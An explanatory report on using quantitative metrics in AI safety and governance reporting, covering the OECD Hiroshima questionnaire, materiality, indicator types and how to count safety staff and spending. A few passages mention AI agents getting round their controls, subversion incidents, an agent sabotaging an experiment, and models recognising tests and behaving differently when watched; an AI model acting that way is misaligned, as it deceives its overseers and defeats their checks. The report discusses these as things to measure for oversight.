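# Quantitative metrics in AI safety and governance reporting: comparing organisations, models and systems, and measuring the return on safety spending

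## What AI safety reports contain and why people want numbers in them

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) use safety and governance reports to tell customers, regulators, researchers, investors and other outsiders about the risks of their technology and how they handle those risks. These reports mostly consist of prose about policies, committees and testing programmes. Readers may learn that a company attacks its own models to find weaknesses, which is known as red teaming, but not how often the attacks succeed.

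People therefore want indicators, or metrics, which here both mean numbers with a fixed definition, such as incidents per million sessions. A hospital choosing between two chatbot suppliers wants to know which product misbehaves less, and an executive who approves a safety team's budget wants to know what the money buys, but current reports don't help either of them much.

### The kinds of report

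A *system card* accompanies a model or product and describes its abilities, limits and safety test results. A *safety framework* is a standing policy in which a company defines levels of dangerous capability, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. A *responsible AI report* covers the whole company: who is in charge of risk, how the company trains its staff, and what happens after an incident. In *financial filings*, listed companies tell shareholders about AI alongside their other business risks.

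The boundaries are loose. Anthropic, for example, also publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the August 2026 edition was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share mentioning AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports discussed AI risk in a way Jaworski classed as substantive, about a tenth of those that mentioned it. Seven reports in the whole collection disclosed harm. The classifier's labels agreed only moderately with those of human readers, so 4.3% is a rough figure, though a gap this large would probably remain even if many passages were misclassified.

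### Organisation, model and system

Before comparing two numbers, a reader needs to know the *unit of reporting* for each, which can be an organisation, a model or a system. Anthropic in the spring of 2025 offers examples of all three units.

The organisation is the company itself. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) states that all staff receive security and privacy training when they join and every year after that. A matching indicator would be the share of staff who completed the training in the past year.

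The model is the trained network, which at that time was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had published a system card for it. One indicator for a model is its attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts in a test that make it do something it should refuse.

The system is what a customer uses, such as the chat application Claude.ai. It consists of the model, the interface, the in-conversation reminders that Claude can make mistakes, and any tools and filters around the model.

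The same test can give very different results for a model and for the system built on it. In a hypothetical example, testers send 200 adversarial prompts straight to a model and 40 succeed, a rate of 20%. They then send the same 200 through the finished application, where a filter catches 30 of those 40, leaving 10 successes and a rate of 5%. If a rival publishes a rate of 10% without saying whether it tested a model or an application, readers can't tell whether the rival is doing better or worse. The rival's figure lacks *comparability*, the property that a difference between two reported numbers reflects a difference in the thing measured rather than in the method.

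A document's title does not reliably show whether it covers a model or a system. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, distinguishes model cards, which document one model's development, performance and risks, from system cards, which also document how a system's components interact. But Anthropic's 2025 report uses the combined term "model/system cards" for the documents it issues with each model release.

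### The Hiroshima questionnaire

Anthropic wrote that report in response to the HAIP Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage AI risks. HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 governments began at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December, their ministers adopted guiding principles and a code of conduct with 11 actions for developers of advanced AI. In March 2024, the ministers committed to monitoring how companies apply the code, with help from the OECD, an intergovernmental body that does much of the policy research for rich countries. The OECD tested the questionnaire that summer and launched it in February 2025.

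The OECD publishes the answers in full. According to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the OECD first checks that the organisation is eligible, that every question has an answer and that the links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true.

The first version had 39 questions in seven areas:

- risk identification and evaluation (8 questions)
- risk management and information security (8)
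- transparency reporting on advanced AI systems (5)
- organisational governance, incident management and transparency (8)
- content authentication and provenance, meaning ways of showing that AI made something (2)
- research and investment to advance AI safety (4)
- advancing human and global interests (4)

Hardly any of the questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* call for a number. One includes a part about how often the organisation reviews its security measures, and another includes a part about how often it updates its technical documentation. Question 1e covers whether the organisation uses quantitative or qualitative metrics to evaluate risk, and with what caveats, but not what the metrics showed. Another question concerns which test results the organisation publishes elsewhere. An organisation could therefore complete the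 whole form truthfully without giving any measured results.

Anthropic did this in 2025. In most of its answers, it refers the reader to its Transparency Hub website, and for metrics it just cites two sections of that site. The site and the system card do contain evaluation results. But websites change, and someone who returns a year later to check for improvement may find that the old figures are gone.

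### What the first 24 organisations sent in

By late November 2025, 24 organisations had submitted reports. Nine were Japanese, seven were American, and the other eight came from six other countries. Eighteen were large enterprises, but three had fewer than ten employees. The reports varied widely in length. Microsoft filed 60 pages, Anthropic ten, and the small German consultancy Data Privacy and AI nine, according to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues.

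Bogen and colleagues, working with the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, reviewed all 24 submissions. They also ran a survey with 110 responses and interviewed people who had helped design the framework, people from civil society, and practitioners at large developers and deployers. They recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the survey gathered opinions from a sample that was not representative.

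The clearest finding is that the organisations did not all report on the same thing. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed company policy with documentation of specific models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Eight wrote as developers of AI, six wrote as deployers, who put AI to use, and ten took a mixed or different approach. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which of these it wanted. These differences would make even two submissions full of careful measurements hard to compare.

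The researchers found that organisations described their red teaming and safety evaluations in their submissions but rarely gave error rates, benchmark results or other information a reader could use to judge whether the work was effective. Most also did not distinguish existing practices from those they were planning or piloting. These gaps were partly due to the form. Many questions amounted to "does your organisation do X?", and the OECD had designed them to document approaches, not to evaluate how well they work.

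The companies do seem to have numbers. A 2025 OECD working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed 20 of the submissions. The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, records that organisations combine quantitative metrics with expert judgement when they assess risk, and that suppliers to other businesses disclose information mainly through contracts. So some of what is missing from the public reports probably exists inside the companies or in documents that only their customers see.

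In one sentence of their recommendations, Bogen and colleagues suggest that quantitative measurements could improve comparison across organisations, models and systems, and could give people inside the company "a clearer sense of return on investment". They do not name the measurements or show that either benefit would follow. None of their survey questions dealt directly with numbers or returns, so the suggestion is best read as their own judgement. Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which all filed HAIP reports, give unrestricted money to Brookings, and one author had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. It is hard to see how this recommendation would serve the donors, since it would have them disclose more.

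### Version 2.0

On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched a revised questionnaire that is simpler and more structured, with small and medium-sized firms in mind (OECD, 2026). Respondents now state whether they are model developers, application developers or deployers, and can focus on the questions for that role. New questions cover AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with some independence. The form also links to an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI. Several questions pair tick boxes with free text. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, this lets readers see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out.

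The declaration of roles resolves part of the confusion that the Brookings team found, but numbers are still scarce where readers would first look for them. The first ten questions in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* cover risk classification, testing, incident reports, secure test environments, copyright and privacy. They call for ticks and descriptions, never for a measured result. Many include a field headed "Tools used / Metrics used", where an organisation can name a metric without giving its value. Question 2 has a box for internal benchmarks and standard metrics, with frequency and severity scores as examples. A company that scores severity can tick this box without disclosing the scores.

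Tick boxes do produce numbers about the reporting organisations as a group. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a staff article of 1 December 2026, draws on 31 reports that organisations submitted between June and September. Twenty-six of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Of those 26, 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools, data and memory that the model can reach. These counts are useful to a policymaker who wants to know how common a practice is, but less useful to a buyer, because a firm ticks the same box whether it ran ten red-team tests last year or ten thousand.

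A fuller review has yet to appear. In May the OECD encouraged organisations to submit reports by 1 September 2026 for inclusion in its next analysis. By late November the date had moved to 15 January 2027, and OECD staff wrote that reports received by then would inform a forthcoming analytical report. More than 50 organisations had pledged in May to use the new form. At the end of November the OECD listed 35 reports from the second half of 2026, the 31 already mentioned plus four later ones.

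Putting numbers into these reports might take companies less work than it sounds, at least in Europe. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compared the new questionnaire with the EU's AI Act and code of practice for general-purpose models. Two of its members report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that 80% of the questions refer to requirements that the EU rules also cover. Companies can reuse evidence gathered for one when they answer the other, though that evidence may not be numerical.

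### Comparing companies and justifying budgets

The Brookings sentence joins two purposes that need different data. Take two invented companies, Alder and Birch, which both sell a customer-service assistant. On the same test of the finished product, Alder's attack success rate is 4% and Birch's is 8%. A buyer can use this result to compare the products, but Alder's finance director can't use it alone to judge the $3 million that Alder spent on filters last year (also an invented figure). To calculate the return on that investment, the director has to compare the filters' benefits with their cost. That requires knowing what the rate was before the filters, how many real incidents followed from successful attacks, what each incident cost, and how many there would have been without the filters. The buyer doesn't need most of this information, and Alder would not want to publish it.

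The buyer also needs Alder and Birch to count in the same way. The finance director only needs Alder to count in the same way this year as last, so a definition of "incident" that no other company shares works inside Alder but is useless for comparing companies.

Companies also have different incentives for comparative figures and internal ones. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies may be reluctant to support stronger comparability if it would expose gaps between them and their peers, and participants in the first round told the OECD that they strongly object to any ranking of reports. A figure for internal use does not create this risk, but the internal benefits that companies have described so far are hard to express in dollars. Several told the OECD that preparing a submission had clarified who was responsible for what and had improved communication between technical, legal and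 executive teams, which may well be worth the effort.

Some indicators can serve both purposes. If Alder runs a public test on its product before and after installing the filters, the buyer can see the current level and the finance director can see the change. The director still needs more than the test result to work out what the change was worth.

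## Deciding who the numbers are for and whether to use them

Before adding a number to a safety report, a company should write down who will read it and what that reader will use it to decide. If no plausible value would change the decision, the company can leave the number out. Suppose a hospital choosing between two chatbot suppliers will reject any product that gives unsafe medical advice in more than 1% of test conversations (an invented threshold). A supplier's measured rate of unsafe advice could change the hospital's choice, but the size of the supplier's ethics committee probably couldn't.

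### Six readers and their decisions

The table below gives one decision and one useful number for each of six readers. The decisions and most of the numbers are illustrative. Except in the board's row, the last column follows Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft that the non-profit published in July for companies to test.

| Reader | Decision | Useful number | Reports this reader uses most |
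|---|---|---|---|
| Investor | Whether to hold the company's shares | Share of revenue from high-risk uses of AI | Financial filings, sustainability statements |
| Business customer | Which product to buy | Share of test conversations in which the finished product gives unsafe advice | System cards, incident reports |
| Regulator | Which company to inspect | Median days between discovering a serious incident and reporting it | Filings, system cards, incident reports, reports required by law |
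| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | Yearly losses from AI incidents over the past five years | Financial filings, system cards, incident reports |
| Safety researcher | Which failures to study | Times an AI agent got round its controls, per million tasks | System cards, transparency reports, incident reports |
| The company's board | Whether to approve a release | Severe red-team findings still unfixed | Internal reports |

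The investor's number comes from the draft, which has defence, employment decisions and mental health advice among its examples of high-risk uses. An investor can use the number to estimate roughly how much income a new law or a run of lawsuits could threaten, but it doesn't help the hospital.

The number to report to researchers is one that outsiders can't collect. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which proposes ways to track how far AI is taking over AI research, recommends that companies record incidents of AI subversion, among other things. It recommends that third parties working from public sources start with the number of researchers and how companies divide their computing power.

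People who need a number may not see it if it appears in the wrong document. Partnership on AI's *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) reviewed 50 large companies, half of them technology firms, and found that their formal reports sometimes mentioned system cards but never gave the cards' findings. An investor who reads only the annual report would therefore not see the test results.

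Evidence from mining suggests that where numbers are published matters a lot. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made listed US mine owners include their injuries and safety citations in their financial filings, although a government website already published the same records. Hans Christensen and three colleagues compared these owners' mines with mines whose owners didn't have to do this. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, the requirement cut citations by about 11% and injuries by 13%, and lowered productivity by 0.9%. Share prices also reacted more to a citation when it appeared in a filing as well as on the website. Because the numbers were already public, the study shows the effect of putting them in front of investors. It didn't test whether reporting in prose would have had the same effect.

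### Materiality and the Partnership on AI draft

Reporting standards already have a similar test, called *materiality*. Information is material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of a report's main users. Those users are investors and lenders under *financial materiality*, while under *impact materiality* they include civil society groups, governments and academics who want to know how the company affects people and the environment. Partnership on AI keeps both definitions and adds no new duties. It advises companies to leave out immaterial details even where a standard lists them, because important information can be hard to find in a long report.

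The choice between the two kinds of materiality affects which harms readers learn about. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the US securities filings of the companies that had provided or deployed the systems. Those filings follow financial materiality. For half of the incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk beforehand and did not disclose it in its next filing. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but for only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation and damage to news media. The researchers counted any mention of the relevant type of risk, however general, so they treat the half that was covered as an upper limit.

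Materiality also depends on the size of the company. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a misleading AI-generated image in Google Search may be too small relative to Alphabet's revenue for investors to care. The same incident might be material at a start-up. A count of "material AI incidents" would therefore be a poor way to compare companies, because it could make large ones look safer than small ones.

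In the "Metrics and Targets" section of its draft, Partnership on AI recommends that companies describe how they track whether their approach to AI works, which metrics they use and what goals they have set. It also warns that AI metrics are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects are "not suited to numeric measurement". It doesn't list those effects, and leaves companies to judge which metrics would help a reader decide. It generally advises that numbers are often most useful alongside an explanation.

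One question in this part is how a company calculates the return on investment (ROI) for responsible AI. Partnership on AI gives two kinds of benefit as examples, costs reduced or avoided and revenue generated or protected, but no formula. Asking for the method makes sense because if a company reported only a 180% return on its safety work (an invented figure), readers couldn't tell how much was money it actually saved and how much was its own estimate of losses that never happened.

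### The case for numbers

Readers can use numbers to see changes that a written description can hide. For example, a company can print the same sentence about bias three years in a row while complaints about bias double. Partnership on AI reviewed 50 companies and found that they often listed risks such as bias and privacy without giving trends, severity or likelihood. Almost everything the companies disclosed about AI's effects on people and society was qualitative.

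Numbers also make claims easier to check. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examined over 7,800 filings about AI of the kind US companies use to announce important events. Around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided bad news. A company that reports in prose can choose which events to describe, but one that has committed to publishing its median time to fix a severe flaw has to publish it in a bad year too, or explain why it stopped.

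Bogen and colleagues argue that a reporting framework becomes more valuable to companies once readers can identify the "best in class". Currently, a company with an excellent red team and a company with a mediocre one can write much the same paragraph about their red teaming, so the first gets little credit for its extra work.

### The case against

Numbers can look more exact or more comparable than they are. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, documents how researchers reuse labels such as "accuracy" and "safety score" for quantities that they define, judge and add up differently. Small samples cause a separate problem. If a supplier tests 200 conversations and finds three with unsafe advice, it can report a rate of 1.5%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 4.3%. A rival with five failures in 200 has a rate of 2.5% and may well be just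 as safe. (Both suppliers are invented.)

Reporting is harder for small firms. Bogen and colleagues heard that small and medium-sized firms may lack the staff and policy knowledge to complete even the existing HAIP questionnaire. Jaworski found that companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, discuss AI as a risk less often, and thinks the likely reasons are lighter governance rules and fewer resources. Small firms also have less data. A firm with no incidents in 3,000 sessions can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about one in a thousand, which is a weak result for a product it hopes to sell to millions of people. Nobody seems to have good figures on the cost of reporting, though version 2.0 of the OECD questionnaire has an optional field for staff time and annual expenses on compliance.

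Companies may also favour whatever is easy to count. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* puts lists of what AI systems have permission to do among the easiest starting points for tracking oversight. Counting subversion incidents takes more effort, and looking back to see whether oversight worked takes the most. A company under pressure to publish will probably begin with the permission list and may never get to the harder measures. Staff may also work to improve the published figure instead of the safety it is meant to measure.

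Numbers can expose a company's weaknesses, and a company that fears this can decline to join a voluntary scheme. The best evidence on this comes from Japan.

### What companies told researchers in Tokyo

In April and May 2025, three researchers at Japanese universities interviewed people from 11 of the first 19 organisations to file HAIP reports. Seven were Japanese companies, and the other four were Microsoft, Salesforce, OpenAI and Google. Most interviewees had drafted their company's report, and they spoke for themselves rather than their employers. On 3 June, the researchers presented their findings at the University of Tokyo to a meeting that included government officials, academics, members of Japan's AI Safety Institute and most of the interviewees.

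The companies wrote for different readers. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) identifies five audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business and technical partners, the general public, and the company's own staff. Companies that sell to other businesses tended to write technical reports to help clients assess them, while those writing for the public put readability first. The researchers think this partly explains why the reports varied so much in length. They propose that each organisation name its main audience at the top of its report. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire begins with questions about the organisation's role and size, not its intended readers.

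At the June meeting, the researchers also showed a set of evaluation criteria and a sample ranking of the reports. Some participants objected strongly. In a presentation that July, *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), they reported that many companies oppose any ranking or scoring that ignores differences between business models. For example, a telecoms operator that runs someone else's model would have different things to report from a laboratory that trains its own. Ema and colleagues came to share this concern. They warn auditors, rating agencies and journalists that crude rankings could lead companies to focus on their rank, and they want readers to count submitting a report in a company's favour.

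This study is good evidence that some volunteers dislike rankings, but weaker evidence that numbers would drive them away. The researchers don't say how many people objected, and companies have an interest in avoiding comparison. The study also provides little evidence about small participants, because the eight organisations the researchers couldn't interview included a small German consultancy and a Korean school. Business isn't against comparison in principle. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) welcomed the framework partly because it could make risk measures comparable, while stressing that participation is voluntary.

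Publishing a number is also a smaller step than ranking companies. A company can report its rate of unsafe advice without anyone combining it with other figures into a score. But once ten companies publish this rate, any journalist can rank them by it, so part of the objection to rankings still applies.

Of the four objections, deterrence seems the most serious for voluntary public reports. Unlike the mine owners, who could not leave their scheme, AI companies can leave HAIP, and those with the worst figures have the most reason to. If they did, the remaining reports would make the industry look safer than it is. The objection is much weaker for figures that a supplier gives a customer under contract or that a regulator can demand, and it doesn't apply to figures for the board. Companies can limit false precision and the burden of reporting by publishing fewer numbers and explaining them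 properly. Prose can also create false confidence, since readers may trust a phrase like "rigorous testing" when there is no evidence behind it.

### When a tick or a description works better

Some facts can't be usefully expressed as numbers. A customer who wants to know whether staff can interrupt an AI agent in the middle of a task needs a yes or no, and version 2.0 of the questionnaire has a box for this. Investors often want this kind of fact too. In a 2024 survey by Glass Lewis, which advises shareholders on how to vote, 65% of US investors said companies should clearly disclose the board's role in overseeing AI (Society for Corporate Governance, 2026). The name of the responsible committee would be more useful to them than the number of meetings at which AI came up, which a board could easily inflate.

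A yes tells the reader more when few companies can give it. In Partnership on AI's review, 84% of companies disclosed a risk of breaking technology laws or facing liability, so one more company doing so is hardly news. By contrast, only 2.3% of companies report a formal complaints mechanism for AI issues, according to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*. (The two figures describe different groups of companies.)

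Dated descriptions suit rare events and changes in practice. After an accident in October 2023, the driverless taxi company Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles. Readers need to know what went wrong, when the company fixed it and whether the fix covers every vehicle, which a count of one recall would leave out. Dates also show which practices already exist and which are only planned, a distinction the Brookings team found unclear in most HAIP reports. For example, a company could write, "Since 1 March, two named executives have had to approve every release."

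IFRS S1, an international standard for reporting sustainability risks to investors, offers a precedent for omitting figures. A company can leave out figures for a risk's financial effects if it can't separate those effects from others, or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. Many estimates of the harm an AI safeguard has prevented would probably meet both conditions.

A reported number usually needs some explanation beside it. Since February 2020, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has expected listed companies to explain the performance metrics in their filings. According to KPMG's *SEC issues MD&A guidance on KPIs and metrics* (2020), a company should define the metric, show how it is calculated, and state why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. Deloitte's *2.4 Certain Financial or Operating Metrics* adds key estimates and assumptions to the list.

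Incident counts need this text more than most numbers, because a company that looks harder for incidents finds more of them. Jaworski makes the related point that the few harms disclosed in annual reports are a poor guide to how many occurred. Suppose Alder, the invented company from the previous section, reports 12 serious incidents per million sessions, up from 7 the year before. If it relied on customer complaints in the first year and added a weekly check of 5,000 random sessions in the second, its product may not have got worse. Unless the report mentions the added checks, the increase would look like a decline in safety.

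### A decision procedure

For each number that a company is thinking of reporting, it can work through these steps:

1. Name one reader and one decision.
2. Write down two realistic values that would lead that reader to decide differently. If there aren't any, drop the number.
3. If the reader only needs to know whether something exists, answer yes or no and give the date from which the answer holds.
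4. If the event is rare or the practice has just changed, write a dated description.
5. Check that there are enough cases to count, and that the company can afford to count them the same way next year. If not, describe the matter in words and explain why there is no figure.
6. Put the number in the document that the reader already uses. If publishing it would make the company withdraw from a voluntary scheme, give it to the customer or regulator directly.
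7. Add the definition, the method of calculation, the main assumptions and any change since last time.

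## Choosing what to measure

Once a company knows who will read its numbers, it has to decide which ones to report. Suppose Alder, the invented company, wants to show how it protects its customer-service assistant from attacks. It could report an *input* (the $3 million it spent on filters), an *activity* (the number of red-team exercises it ran), a *test result* (how often attacks succeeded in those exercises) or an *outcome* (how many customers lost money or private data). Readers mostly care about outcomes, but inputs and activities are much easier to count.

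### Inputs

Inputs are the staff, money and computing power that go into safety work. Published figures often cover single projects. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped rewrite the company's internal rules for AI, and over 250 licensed clinicians helped evaluate its health assistant, Copilot Health.

Inputs measure effort but not its effect, which is their main weakness. A headcount without hours is a poor measure even of effort, since 250 clinicians who each spend an afternoon on a product do less work than one who spends a year on it. Inputs are also hard to compare between companies, because companies can define safety work very differently.

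### Activities

Activities are the safety tasks a company does. From July 2025 to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release. It also carried out over 450 reviews of "Sensitive Uses", which include uses that could seriously injure people or restrict their human rights. Its red team ran more than 100 operations in 2025.

These counts can rise without any gain in safety. A company that releases twice as many products will do about twice as many reviews, and some reviews may be much lighter than others. At Microsoft, for example, employees answer a few factual questions about a product, and a tool then directs them to the requirements for its level of risk. Readers would learn more from the number of reviews that changed or stopped a release than from the total.

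Activities are also hard to compare across companies, because one company's red-team "operation" may take ten specialists a week and another's may take one person an afternoon. Training completion rates are easier to compare, but they may all be similar. Microsoft reports that 99% of its employees completed a conduct course in which responsible AI is a prominent topic. If its rivals report 98% or 100%, the figures barely help a buyer tell the companies apart.

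### Test results

Test results show how a model or system behaved under set conditions. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites one from METR, which tests what AI models can do. As of March 2026, the most advanced model succeeded on 80% of tasks that take expert human programmers an hour and ten minutes. This measures ability, which matters for safety because a more able model can do more damage if someone misuses it.

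For the study of UK annual reports, Jaworski tested a classifier built on Google's Gemini 3 Flash model on 474 passages that a person had also labelled. The classifier found 97% of the passages about AI risk, and 82% of the passages it labelled as risk were about risk. The researchers re-examined every disagreement between the person and the classifier and corrected the human labels where necessary. This may have made the classifier look more accurate than it was, since nobody re-examined mistakes that both had made.

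Companies sometimes describe a test without giving a numerical result. Microsoft's staff looked through more than 2,000 images from its MAI-Image-2 model and identified "only a very small number" as potentially harmful. That could mean two images (about 0.1%) or 20 (about 1%).

The main weakness of test results is that models may behave differently in real use. Chan and colleagues warn that models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, so a test could make a model look safer than it is. Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Microsoft reports research in which models complied with harmful requests more often when the prompts seemed hypothetical or free of consequences. Tests also become less useful as models improve. Chan and colleagues report that by February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of all of Anthropic's cyberattack tests, so those tests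 could no longer show whether a later model was more dangerous.

Even so, test results are the easiest of the four kinds to compare, if companies run the same test in the same way. Attack success rates in particular depend heavily on the method.

### Outcomes

Outcomes are what happens in real use, including incidents, the harm they cause and the time a company takes to fix the problem. In 2025, Microsoft's security response centre received over 11,000 submissions about possible problems, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft classed 13% of cases as "AI-derived harm", or about 80 if the percentage refers to those 600. But this category doesn't separate injuries to users from flaws that a researcher demonstrated, so the figure is not a count of people harmed.

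Companies rarely report outcomes to their shareholders. Jaworski's classifier found harm in only nine passages, spread across seven UK annual reports. The researchers read all nine and confirmed that five described a specific past incident that AI had caused. Those five passages came from four reports, or about one report in 2,500.

The true number of disclosures could be somewhat higher. The 474 test passages contained no real example of harm, so the test couldn't measure how many examples the classifier misses. The search also skipped passages that described AI only in vague terms such as "intelligent systems". However, Jaworski thinks the count is low mainly because companies report incidents elsewhere, and recommends enforcement records, incident databases and lawsuits as additional sources.

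The main weakness of measuring outcomes is that a company can count only the incidents it finds. Comparing companies is also difficult unless they define incidents the same way and divide the count by the same measure of use. The worst harms are rare, so a company that has had no disasters may be safe or may have been lucky.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A *leading indicator* changes before the harm it is used to predict, and a *lagging indicator* changes after the harm has occurred. If Alder's attack success rate rises in March and customer losses rise in May, the test result is the leading indicator and the losses are the lagging one. Inputs, activities and test results are mostly used as leading indicators, while outcomes are lagging indicators.

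The same metric can be both a leading and a lagging indicator. An AI agent's sabotage of an experiment inside a laboratory, for example, is a lagging indicator of a flaw in the agent's training but a leading indicator of a worse accident after release. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of the metrics they propose for AI research are lagging, so there may be much less time to act once a worrying trend appears. Test scores give earlier warning but are an imprecise guide to what will happen in practice.

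A company should therefore check whether its leading indicators predict later outcomes. Alder could compare each quarter's attack success rate with the number of incidents in the following quarter. If there is no relationship after several years, the test may be measuring the wrong thing, or Alder may have fixed the problems each time the test exposed them. To tell which, Alder needs to record what it changed after each bad result.

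### What computer security measures

Computer security has a longer history of choosing indicators. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to the subject, SP 800-55. According to Nextgov's *NIST updates guidelines for measuring information security* (2008), the 2008 edition had three types of measure: implementation, effectiveness/efficiency and impact. The current edition, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), treats effectiveness and efficiency as separate types. The AI examples in this table are illustrative.

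| Type | What it shows | Security example from the guide | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Whether controls are in place | Share of systems with up-to-date patches | Share of products that a red team has tested |
| Effectiveness | How well controls work | Change over five years in the share of incidents caused by badly configured access controls | Share of attacks that a filter stops |
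| Efficiency | How quickly controls reveal problems and staff deal with them | Average time to respond to an incident, compared with its cost | Median days to fix a severe flaw |
| Impact | How security affects the organisation's mission | Known costs of breaches at similar organisations | Yearly losses from AI incidents |

Implementation measures mostly cover activities. Effectiveness measures can cover test results or outcomes, because a company can find out how well a filter works either by attacking it in tests or by counting the attacks that get past it in real use. There is no separate type for inputs. Schroeder and colleagues give the share of the budget spent on security controls as an example of an impact measure, but it is better treated as an input because it doesn't show what the money achieved.

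In the guide, Schroeder and colleagues also recommend starting with implementation measures and putting more resources into the other types once the controls are in place. Organisations never drop implementation measures entirely, because they still need a record of what exists. The same order makes sense for AI, since a bank that doesn't know how many AI systems it runs can't work out what share of them it has tested.

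The measure should also match what the organisation is trying to protect. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of an organisation whose priority is keeping a public website available. An accurate daily count of how often outsiders scan its network for openings wouldn't help it keep the site up.

### Safety's share of staff, spending and computing power

Microsoft writes that it invests in responsible AI "with the same seriousness we bring to advancing AI systems". One way to test a statement like this is to measure the share of a company's staff, spending or computing power that goes to safety, but a company can calculate that share in many ways.

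#### Who counts as safety staff

Suppose Cedar, an invented AI laboratory, has 3,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are researchers. Sixty of the researchers run red-team tests or work on alignment, which means making a model pursue the goals its developers intend. Outside research, another 140 employees work on security, usage rules and legal compliance. Cedar could truthfully report that safety staff make up 6% of its researchers (60 of 1,000), 2% of all employees (60 of 3,000) or, if it also counts the 140 outside research, 6.7% of all employees (200 of 3,000). It should not report 20% (200 of 1,000), because 140 of the 200 aren't researchers.

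Chan and colleagues recommend counting AI researchers team by team. They leave out legal, marketing and other business staff, and people who build products on existing models. If Cedar published its figures this way, readers could choose which teams to count as safety teams.

Some safety work happens outside safety teams. Microsoft has "responsible AI champions" throughout its product groups, and a count of central staff would miss them. Counting every champion as a full-time safety employee would overstate the number of staff working on safety. The usual solution is to convert part-time work into full-time equivalents. To use invented figures, 400 champions who spend a tenth of their time on safety would count as 40 full-time employees.

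#### How to divide shared work

Much of the work on a model serves several purposes at once. For example, the last stages of training can make a model both more useful and better at refusing dangerous requests. Say Cedar spends $40 million on this training, and 15% of the training examples concern safety. It could calculate the safety cost in any of these ways:

- **By main purpose.** If Cedar decides that the main purpose is usefulness, the safety cost is zero.
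- **By share of use.** Safety gets 15% of the cost, or $6 million.
- **By extra cost.** If the same training without the safety examples would have cost $38 million, the safety cost is $2 million.

The extra cost is the most useful figure for deciding whether to keep the safety examples. For a published share, dividing by use is probably better, because it assigns part of the common costs to safety. Either way, Cedar should state its method and use the same one every year.

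Computing power raises the same problem. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how much of it goes to each kind of work, such as early training, later training, evaluation, experiments, AI tools for the company's own staff, and service to customers. None of these categories is specific to safety, and even evaluation can include tests that only measure ability. To measure safety's share, a company would also have to label each computing job by purpose. The software that Chan and colleagues suggest for sorting jobs automatically could perhaps add this label too.

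Outsiders are unlikely to see the detail, because competitors could learn a lot from it. In 2024, many leading AI companies stopped publishing how much computing power they used for early training, although the EU's AI Act requires some disclosure.

#### Why the share can fall while effort rises

A share also depends on how fast the rest of the company grows. These figures for Cedar are invented:

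| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety researchers | 60 | 90 |
| All researchers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Safety's share of researchers | 6% | 7.5% |
| Spending on safety research | $50 million | $90 million |
| All research and development spending | $1 billion | $3 billion |
| Safety's share of spending | 5% | 3% |

Cedar's spending on safety research rose by 80%, but its share of total spending fell from 5% to 3%, while safety's share of researchers went up. The two shares can move in opposite directions because computing power took most of the new money. Chan and colleagues propose a metric that would show this, the *capital share*, which is the cost of computing power for research and development divided by all research and development spending. If Cedar's capital share rose from 60% to 80%, readers would see why safety's share of staff rose while its share of spending fell.

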